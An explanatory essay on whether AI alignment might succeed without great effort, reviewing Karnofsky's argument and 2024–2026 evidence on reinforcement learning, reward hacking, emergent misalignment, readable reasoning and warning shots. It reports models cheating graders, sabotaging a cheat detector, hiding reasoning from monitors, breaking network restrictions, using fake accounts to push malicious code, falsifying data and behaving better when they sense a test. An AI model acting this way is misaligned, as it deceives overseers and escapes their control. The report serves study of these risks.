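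Suppose a million AIs of similar power are running and 99% of them are aligned. If each of the 10,000 misaligned ones has an independent one-in-20,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them does. So besides being in the majority, the aligned AIs have to make each misaligned one much less likely to succeed.

Karnofsky gives some reasons to think they would. With aligned AIs working throughout the economy, a rogue system would find it hard to escape or gather resources, and one that expected to lose would have less reason to try. He adds that individuals who want to cause mass destruction turn up from time to time and have not destroyed civilisation. That record is less reassuring about weapons nobody has had yet than about past technology.

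### Three objections taken together

Karnofsky lists three common arguments that his picture is hopeless, and thinks each is plausible but less than 50% likely to be right:

- AI could become much more powerful than its supervisors so quickly that people never get aligned human-level AI to help them.
- It could be very hard to reach even human-level ability without ambitious, misaligned aims, as Soares believes.
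- Attackers could have such an advantage that a few misaligned AIs cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them.

But any one of these objections might refute the picture, so we need to know the chance that none is right, which depends on how they are related. In the table, "least overlap" means that the objections are right in different possible futures as far as the numbers allow, and "full overlap" means that they are either all correct or all wrong.

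| Chance that each objection is right | None right, least overlap | None right, independent | None right, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 34% | 70% |
| 40% | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| 49% | 0% | 13% | 51% |

Someone could therefore think each objection is probably wrong and still expect at least one to be right. Soares reasons similarly. He told Karnofsky that he is nearly certain of doom because there are many separate ways to fail, not because he is nearly certain of claims like the one they were debating.

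Wiblin raised a similar worry in the 80,000 Hours interview, listing misuse, power grabs and mistreatment of the AIs themselves among the things that could still go wrong after early alignment. Karnofsky answered partly that the dangers are linked, because AIs safe enough to be useful could help with all the others. He also thinks most of the dangers would do limited harm. An objection can be right without making a takeover certain. If each of the three objections is 40% likely to be right, and a correct objection leads to takeover only half the time, the chance of escaping all three is 51% instead of 22%, assuming they are independent. But the basic plan could still fail even if none of the objections is right. The claim of "more than 10%" holds up under many of these assumptions, but rating three objections at a little under half each is not enough evidence to expect success with confidence.

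Competition may also shorten the period in which human-level AI can help. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) criticised in late November what they take to be Anthropic's real plan, which is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause to spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. That might still be enough time for a lot of work, since a million copies of an AI working at ten times human speed would do about 580,000 person-years of work in three weeks. But some experiments take time however many researchers there are, and somebody has to check whether the results can be trusted.

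### Alignment by default

Some people hope for more than harmless AI that buys time, and think an AI might come to share human values without any special effort. Wentworth (2020) explains in *Alignment By Default* how this could happen. Neural networks trained to predict things often develop a simple internal representation of a concept such as "tree". A tree is enormously complicated, but almost none of its detail affects anything far away. The concept keeps the detail that does, so many different systems find it useful. Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions. He expects "human" to be one, with human values as a part of it, much as a branching pattern is part of a tree. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will represent human values simply.

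A system can represent human values without caring about them. The next step is to train it on feedback about what people want, which is always an imperfect proxy. With luck, the easiest way for the system to do well in training is to use the concept of human values it already has. The feedback has to be accurate enough to point to that concept, but noisy enough that the system doesn't learn to model and satisfy the feedback process instead. Wentworth says there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working, mostly because training might select systems that only look aligned.

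The combined probability of the two steps is between 7% and 14%. Wentworth's own estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, so "by default" here means "without special effort", not "as the expected result". If it worked, the AI would have a basically correct idea of human values and could safely help design its successors, but nobody could be sure that it had worked.

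Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope were far more confident, putting the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Byrnes (2023) reports this estimate in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* but disagrees strongly. Belrose and Pope argue that developers can inspect and alter every part of an AI, choose what it learns from and decide what to reward. Parents, teachers and employers have no such control over anyone, and most people still turn out reasonably well.

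In the discussion under Byrnes's reply, the researcher Sam Marks granted the optimists many of these advantages. But controlling an AI's rewards doesn't determine what it learns from them. If people press a thumbs-up button whenever the AI makes them happy, it might come to value the button instead of their happiness. Humans form addictions, so the comparison with them is not entirely reassuring.

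Participants in the discussion also differed over which AIs they meant. Someone can be very optimistic about systems that are not much smarter than the smartest humans and still fear much more capable ones. One participant replied that the optimism should partly carry over, since safe human-level AIs would help people deal with the more capable systems that follow. This is Karnofsky's route again, and it leaves a chance of failure well above 1%. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that humanity's first scientific theories have seldom held up under this sort of strain, and that people could not retrain the AI and try again if this theory was wrong.

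Even if Belrose and Pope are right about control, controllable AI could still lead to a bad outcome. Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the central issue is how much power superintelligence gives to itself or its user. Even if the extinction risk were only 1%, a dictator or a doomsday cult could still use an obedient AI.

### What Karnofsky has said since 2025

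Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, told 80,000 Hours that July that he still felt pretty good about *Success without dignity*. He guessed that there would "probably" be a happy ending even if people did a horrible job, and he scored humanity's handling of AI at close to 0 out of 10. The programme's summary puts his odds at roughly even. That is much higher than his earlier "more than 10%", but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier one was a lower bound for a future in which the safety field hardly grew.

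Karnofsky had set out his reasons in a privately shared document, "Less Dignity, More Hope". The "less dignity" referred mostly to politics. Governments had seemed to take the danger seriously in 2023, but fairly moderate attempts at regulation had since met with great hostility. He had more hope mostly for technical reasons. Well-known charts had shown AI passing almost instantly from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a "village idiot", then Einstein, then superintelligence. Karnofsky considers those charts falsified. By his count, researchers had already had two and a half years with AIs capable enough to show early versions of the problems but too weak to take over.

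Karnofsky also now puts more weight on Joe Carlsmith's distinction between an AI that is only misaligned and one that is also power-seeking. Many people would like to rule the world, and nearly all of them follow the rules and do useful work because they have no realistic chance of ruling it. Roughly human-level AIs with some bad motives might do the same. But this argument only applies until a takeover becomes feasible, and Karnofsky acknowledges that a scheming AI's best strategy may be to behave perfectly until people have put it in charge of everything.

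Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic gives readers another reason to check his argument for themselves. His wife co-founded the company, and Wiblin estimated the family's stake at tens of millions of dollars and conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said that people shouldn't trust him in general.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is also hopeful but does not treat success as the default. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the belief that doom is inevitable is false and self-fulfilling. He also thinks it is deeply unclear whether humanity's institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will give them, and he wants a battle plan. Complacency could cause failure in the same way as despair, by discouraging people from trying.

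### Luck and effort

Karnofsky thinks the world is near the middle of the logistic success curve, where extra effort changes the odds most, so he did not write *Success without dignity* to help people relax. He expects many good measures to go unused and the ones people adopt to be unreliable. He thinks most successful ventures look like this up close, including the eradication of smallpox, the spread of solar power and whatever has prevented the use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Flawed measures can still work, just as a bed net with large holes can still keep someone from getting malaria.

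These examples show that a messy response can be good enough, which is all Karnofsky needs to answer people who think success takes near-perfect execution. Because the examples are all successes, they can't show how often badly run efforts succeed.

A simple model shows how luck and effort could combine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that things will be fine whatever anyone does, a 30% chance that nothing people could realistically do will help, and a 50% chance that the outcome depends on their work. If better work raises the chance of success in the last case from 40% to 60%, the overall chance goes from 40% to 50%. The work matters only if success is possible but not guaranteed, and nobody knows in advance which case they are in.

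This affects what people should work on. Someone who thinks only a miracle can save humanity will want to gain time and look for brilliant people with unexpected ideas. Karnofsky thinks many duller things would help too, such as better computer security, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that the first view appeals partly to people who would prefer to avoid such work. His own view is open to a similar accusation, since it makes gradual improvements at an AI company look valuable and he now works on them. In early 2026 he defended a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, after leading the rewrite. He wanted the policy to reduce risk as much as possible for a given cost to the business, and he rejected the idea that only dramatically better safety measures would make a difference.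 Such improvements will probably achieve very little if Soares is right about training, but some of them could decide the outcome if Karnofsky is right.

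## Whether AI training has stayed as fortunate as hoped

Karnofsky guessed in 2023 that developers would move away from the favourable mix of a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning, and they quickly did. Some of his four conditions have since fared better than others. Models also now do much of their thinking in text that people can read, a useful property he had not listed.

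### The growth of reinforcement learning

The change began in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. During training, a model attempts many problems, and an automatic check marks each final answer or program as right or wrong. The developer then reinforces whatever thinking led to the right ones, without anyone approving the individual steps. Karnofsky had observed in 2023 that rewarding the outcomes of long episodes was unwieldy and that the most capable AIs had received little such training. Mathematics and programming problems that a computer can check made this kind of training practical.

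The computing used for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), with a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) had attributed the major gains in ability to this computing. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor, which makes programming tools, put more computing into reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the underlying model. Digital Applied thinks the same is now true at the leading laboratories, but one coding model is weak evidence for that. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that public data is sparse and that reinforcement learning has probably become much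 more efficient since o1. If so, the computing figures understate how much this training changes a model.

Spending on reinforcement learning can't keep increasing tenfold for long. If it started at 1% of the cost of pretraining, two such increases would make the costs equal, and a third would make reinforcement learning most of the total. But there is little reason to expect its share to fall back to the 2023 level. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) extrapolates from a formula fitted to training results and finds that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rises as the total budget grows. Pretraining remains valuable too, since a model that predicts text better scores higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to keep pretraining, which gives models human-like concepts, and to add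 more reinforcement learning, which worried Karnofsky.

His hope that people would supervise the steps, and not just reward the result, has mostly not come true. This may matter less than he feared while the tasks are short and checkable, because a model solving an equation has few opportunities to deceive anyone. It matters more as developers train models on long, open-ended work. Developers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same long tasks, rewarding one for results and having reviewers approve the other's steps, then comparing how often each deceives people on unfamiliar tasks. If there were little difference, losing supervision of the steps would not matter much.

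### Whether the feedback is accurate

Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. It happens during the training of leading models, and it shows that feedback is inaccurate. Anthropic searched several hundred thousand training transcripts of its Claude Mythos Preview model, according to the notes in *Reward Hacking*. The model tried to get round network restrictions to download something that would shorten its task in about 0.05% of episodes, and it succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. At that rate, a million episodes would include about 100 successes, and each could teach the model to do it again unless the graders noticed.

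Cheating is more common where honest success is hard. The evaluation organisation METR studied agents at four AI companies in February and March 2026 and found cheating in 16% of the successes on hard tasks, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR did not measure training, but if cheating were as common there and graders missed it, about one in six rewards on hard tasks would go to cheating. Developers can't easily avoid hard tasks, because a model learns little from problems it already solves every time.

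There is also good news about the accuracy of training feedback. Karnofsky expected companies to improve it for ordinary commercial reasons, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this happening. OpenAI changed how it graded Astra, which was released in September, and penalised cheating wherever it came up in training. To test for cheating, it took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier way to get the answer in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on this infrastructure in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly 1.3% of the time.

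OpenAI had not built traps like this into the training, so Astra's restraint seems to have carried over from other tasks. The company concedes that two planted services in one kind of challenge provide little evidence about other work. It designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Karnofsky expected progress to come about in roughly this way, with a company spending money to avoid repeating an embarrassing failure.

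An audit of the rewards would settle the matter. Experts could take a random sample of highly rewarded episodes, on tasks of increasing difficulty, and count the cheats that the graders missed. If the rate of missed cheats stayed near zero even on tasks that take a team of experts to check, the feedback would be about as accurate as Karnofsky hoped. Human-level systems are the right ones to audit, because people cannot reliably check the work of a superintelligence.

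### How models generalise from bad behaviour

Experiments since 2025 suggest that models trained on inaccurate feedback can learn much more than the particular cheat it rewards. If they learned only that cheat, some inaccurate feedback would be tolerable.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security holes and did not mention them. They asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o did not do this. The effect disappeared in a control experiment that used the same code but had the requests explain that it was for a computer security class.

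Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a company could accidentally cause the kind of broad misbehaviour that earlier work had produced with artificial training data. The researchers gave a pretrained model some documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating. Ordinary safety training with chat-like conversations then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some of its work as an agent.

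Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped more. It cheated as much as before, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Together with the computer security class, this suggests that a model learns partly from what an action implies about whoever performs it. This looks like the human-like generalisation that Karnofsky hoped pretraining would produce, but the same kind of generalisation can lead a model that cheats to conclude that it is the sort of character who cheats. Developers can influence that conclusion with just one sentence if they know about the loophole, but they often don't.

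Bad behaviour can also spread without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by a cheat that the instructions forbade. It could instead submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each agent's submissions and whether the system had accepted them. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

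The habit of cheating did not always last. Within one conversation, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%, so most of the difference disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second. In one experiment with a single cheater, warnings from honest teammates reduced the number of agents who cheated from 61 of 80 to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

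Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is strong evidence that contagion is not inevitable, though Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

Karnofsky's idea that a large majority of aligned AIs could keep a few misaligned ones in check works best if the AIs fail independently, and Vaid's agents did not. Tests of one model at a time could therefore make a workforce of AIs look safer than it is. However, these results come from roughly human-level systems doing one kind of task, so we can't infer from them how a much more capable AI would generalise. Repeating Anthropic's experiment on successively larger models would help us find out. If larger models confined the cheating to the tasks where they learned it, good behaviour would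 look like the natural generalisation. If the misbehaviour spread further or survived the one-sentence remedy, Soares's view would look more plausible.

### Whether models form ambitious goals

The evidence on ambitious goals is mostly favourable so far. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding work with Astra in place of the original model, and had a monitor rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave no 4s, the rating for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. Most of the behaviour it flagged came from eagerness to finish the task and from reading instructions too permissively. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

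The monitor found no such plans in 54,218 tasks, but even if the tasks were independent and the monitor perfect, the true rate could be as high as about one in 18,000 (the usual 95% upper bound, 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a billion tasks would contain about 55,000 such plans. The monitor also relied on the model's written reasoning, which may not show everything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects, invented identities to deceive the developers, and sometimes made honest contributions first to gain their trust. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 runs in 500. Everything was simulated,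 and Astra often considered that possibility, so AISI is unsure how much the results reveal about real situations. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

All of this looks like extreme persistence on an assigned task rather than a system pursuing ambitions of its own, so Karnofsky's claim that current methods don't clearly produce maximisers has held up. But Soares had argued that a model would easily learn to gather options and remove obstacles, and would learn restraint less reliably. Building a stranger's trust to slip malicious code past him is a good example of the first, and the model's restraint here depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. People can usually catch and correct a human-level agent that behaves like this, but a superintelligence with the same habits might do enormous damage during an ordinary assignment without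 wanting anything for itself.

The strongest evidence against Karnofsky's view would be a model pursuing the same unrequested aim across unrelated tasks, such as repeatedly acquiring access that none of its work requires. His view would gain the most support if a model worked independently for months without taking extra power that would have been useful, which a few minutes of simulated coding can't show.

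### Reasoning that people can read

Developers let models reason in words because it made the models better at hard problems. It also let people read the reasoning and look for bad intentions. That benefit was luck, since nobody chose the method for that purpose.

Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why reading a model's written reasoning helps and why this safeguard may not last. The paper has authors from universities, safety organisations and several competing AI companies. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model that needs to plan in order to do serious harm may therefore reveal the plan. But rewarding outcomes does nothing to keep the reasoning in clear English, and new designs might let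 models reason in strings of numbers. Developers might also ruin the method by grading the reasoning during training. Korbak and colleagues want companies to measure how readable the reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

Grading the reasoning is the most tempting of these mistakes, because reasoning that describes a cheat looks like something to punish. Vaid summarises work in which Baker and colleagues added a monitor of the reasoning to the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. This complicates Karnofsky's preference for supervising steps. Developers who approve or reject each thought supervise the model more closely, but they may lose the evidence that made supervision worthwhile. Grading only the model's actions seems safer, though Vaid cites a 2026 study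 in which that also led to concealment.

OpenAI's measurements in 2026 show that AI training is becoming less fortunate. One of its tests gives a model a problem together with an instruction about how to think, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning, so a low score is good. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra can solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning. When told to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

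Astra also writes less and often leaves out the evidence a monitor would need. It can do more without writing anything, and AISI's tests suggest the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that difficult plans have to appear in the text.

Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, and OpenAI doesn't know why. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the reasoning. So models may be gaining this control even where developers have mostly avoided the obvious mistake of grading reasoning directly. Anthropic has been less careful. Its August 2026 risk report has a section on exposing reasoning to grading pressure, which it did "quite a lot", according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

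Much of the benefit remains for now. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, although *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on LessWrong, calls OpenAI's claims about this unjustified. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage the company's systems, a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system in everyday use sometimes failed to give such cases the highest priority. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because it can look like an honest failure. In a passage quoted by the news site Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

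The next few models should show whether the decline in readability is lasting. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse the decline, and says it will not accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned. If readability recovers, people could keep using it to supervise human-level systems. It was always less likely to help with superintelligence, which may not need to write down any of the reasoning that today's models have to.

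### What the alignment tests show

By most direct measures, the newest models behave better than earlier ones. The table compares OpenAI's two models on tests from the Astra card. Only the last row comes from ordinary work. The other tests put the models in situations that invite misbehaviour, so those rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
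| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions planted on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the company could not have trained the model to pass them. Independent testers found improvement too. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave the models a simulated research task on the welfare of AIs. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000.

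Anthropic's results have been good but less steady. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour. The following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported the company's best results so far on its automated audit. In September Anthropic reported a slight regression with Claude Fable 5.1 and rated the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment "low", up from "very low". The rating stayed at "low" for Fable 5.2, released in November, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

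The June result for Mythos 5 now deserves some suspicion. After the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code, Anthropic and AISI found it the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models did better because training had improved or because those models were more aware of being tested.

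*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark full of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable grader. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but the results suggest that some of the improvement on traps comes from recognising them.

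During audits, Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal workings for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. They found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about which way the awareness changed the choices, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount the audit. Apollo had a similar problem with Astra, which mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41–51% of samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

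OpenAI's replayed coding work is harder to dismiss. The tasks were real, and a judge asked to pick the original run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. After OpenAI removed the cases in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, but Astra probably does behave better in everyday work. Break-ins into real systems also appear to be rare, at least in testing and training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other sources. The search found the four incidents the company already knew of, all during cybersecurity tests, and nothing else as severe.

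The most useful next step would be to measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is unobserved. Developers could alter that belief directly, by intervening on the model's internal representation of being in a test, and see whether it behaves worse. If the model acted the same either way, all the other scores would be more believable.

### From human-level systems to superintelligence

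Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks the overall direction is encouraging. He titled his early 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. For superintelligence, he hopes to take the same indirect route as Karnofsky, in which aligned AIs of about human level help with the systems that come next. The measurements above are the ones that matter for this plan, since they concern AIs of roughly the level that would have to do the work. Leike is well placed to know the evidence, but he also works for a company whose prospects depend on his being right.

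If the indirect route fails, the measurements are much less reassuring. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up in most situations without the company knowing about it. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models, which is useful evidence only if the next model resembles them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Yudkowsky expects such a change, and he too would predict good behaviour from systems too weak to take over.

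Even the indirect route requires people to know that the AIs are doing their best. If an AI's alignment research is disappointing, the AI may be quietly holding back, or it may be honest and the problem very hard. OpenAI already doubts that it could tell the difference with Astra.

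## Whether accidents and warnings lead to action

OpenAI designed its trap for Astra after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so at least one company has learned something from an accident. Many hopeful stories about AI depend on governments learning from accidents too. In a story from 2022, a trading system causes a stock market crash, and the outcry leads to strict rules that slow AI down and give alignment researchers more time. Whether such a warning comes early enough is mostly luck, but how people respond also depends on how well they have prepared.

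### What makes a warning shot work

For an accident to lead to useful action, its harm has to be visible enough to alarm people who weren't worried before, but limited enough that they can still act. People then have to blame the right cause, and governments have to restrict the activity that creates the larger danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, divides these requirements into eight conditions. One is that the accident is sudden, because people get used to harm that grows slowly. Another is that it surprises people, because an event everyone predicted changes nobody's mind. A third is that somebody has a suitable policy ready when it happens.

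Great harm does not always lead to action. The post notes that COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and that society has since done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. Investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, so they might never find out if someone used AI to engineer a disease. An AI company's records could reveal it, but only if the company had kept the incriminating conversations, recognised them and chosen to hand them over. People would also want AI's help in fighting the disease, so the disaster might speed up AI development.

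A cyberattack would be easier to trace to AI. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, drivers panicked and the White House got involved. An attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians in 2015 was technically more sophisticated but made little lasting impression outside the security community. So a cyberattack can get attention if it disrupts daily life, but the likely response is to buy AI for defence. According to the post, military accidents would probably have much the same effect, because a country that sees what AI weapons can do may want more of them.

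Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks it is a fantasy that a smaller disaster will win people over without much effort from campaigners. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) writes that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone." *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake and then let people shut it down. Any warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, so people might not take it as a warning about superintelligence. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues more hopefully that a concrete incident may make pauses and mandatory oversight discussable, even if they look politically impossible now.

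But governments may regulate only the use involved in the accident. After the stock market crash in the 2022 story, the obvious reform would be to keep AI out of trading. That might prevent another crash, but companies could still train more powerful models. A ban on one use is easier to pass than a broader ban because the accident has identifiable victims and the ban costs most of the industry little. Such a ban would do little to prevent a takeover, which could begin inside the company that built the AI, before its release. Still, rules on use may be a first step, since they give regulators staff, experience and a reason to ask questions.

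The chance that at least one warning works also depends on how many there are. Suppose an accident that happens has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven conditions. A single accident would meet all seven only 21% of the time, but with ten accidents there would be a 90% chance that at least one did. In practice the accidents would not be independent, because each makes the next less surprising. The discussion of Elmore's essay describes this happening before major industrial accidents, when there are plenty of warnings but nothing very bad follows at first, and people have an incentive to ignore them.

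### The ozone hole

People did act in time to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift up into the stratosphere. There, sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants, their most familiar use. According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, the public then lost interest, while manufacturers went on using the same chemicals in refrigerators.

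In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and monitoring but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024) recounts that dozens of countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, only nine months after formal negotiations began. The protocol required them to cut CFCs substantially.

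Accounts differ on whether the discovery of the ozone hole led governments to act. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits it with spurring them to add controls. But Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the talks, and that the case for controls rested on unproven theories. Public pressure wasn't overwhelming either. In an American poll taken just after the signing, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*.

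The ozone hole probably added urgency to a process that was already under way. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains that governments could act quickly because the Vienna Convention had already given the United Nations Environment Programme the power to start negotiations. Under the treaty, independent panels regularly reviewed the science, and governments could tighten the limits without starting again. In March 1988 an international assessment established that CFCs caused the hole and that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere. Governments then sped up the cuts and expanded the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to over 90.

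Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, told Gräslund (*Paul J. Crutzen*, 2000) that politicians won't do anything if scientists say "maybe". The Montreal Protocol is partly a counterexample, since governments accepted large costs while scientists were still saying "maybe". But they agreed to phase out the ozone-depleting chemicals completely only after they had proof.

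Luck had given them time to do this. Crutzen believed that industry might just as easily have chosen bromine over chlorine for its coolants, and bromine is almost 100 times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom. A catastrophic ozone hole might then have formed everywhere, in every season, before scientists understood the cause. Since nobody had considered the atmospheric effects of releasing either element before 1974, Crutzen said in his Nobel lecture, "I can only conclude that mankind has been extremely lucky" (quoted in Rockström 2021, *Obituary for Paul J. Crutzen*).

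The book that includes Crutzen's *The Ozone Hole* (2004) lists more good fortune. Scientists already understood some of the chemistry from studying the effects of supersonic aircraft. The British had measured Antarctic ozone carefully for years, few people lived under the worst of the damage, and the damage was reversible. Better monitoring would have made some of this luck unnecessary. American and Japanese satellites had failed to report the hole because their software rejected readings far below what models predicted. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026) calculates that with instruments as good as today's satellites, scientists could have detected human damage to ozone as early as the late 1950s.

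There was also no visible damage over Antarctica for a long time. Benedick says that chlorine there roughly tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, before it had any apparent effect on ozone. Until then, someone who judged the danger by the harm already done would have seen no reason to act. Recovery is slow too. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts full recovery over Antarctica at around 2066. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026), the American agency that helps measure it, says it would have been larger without the international cuts.

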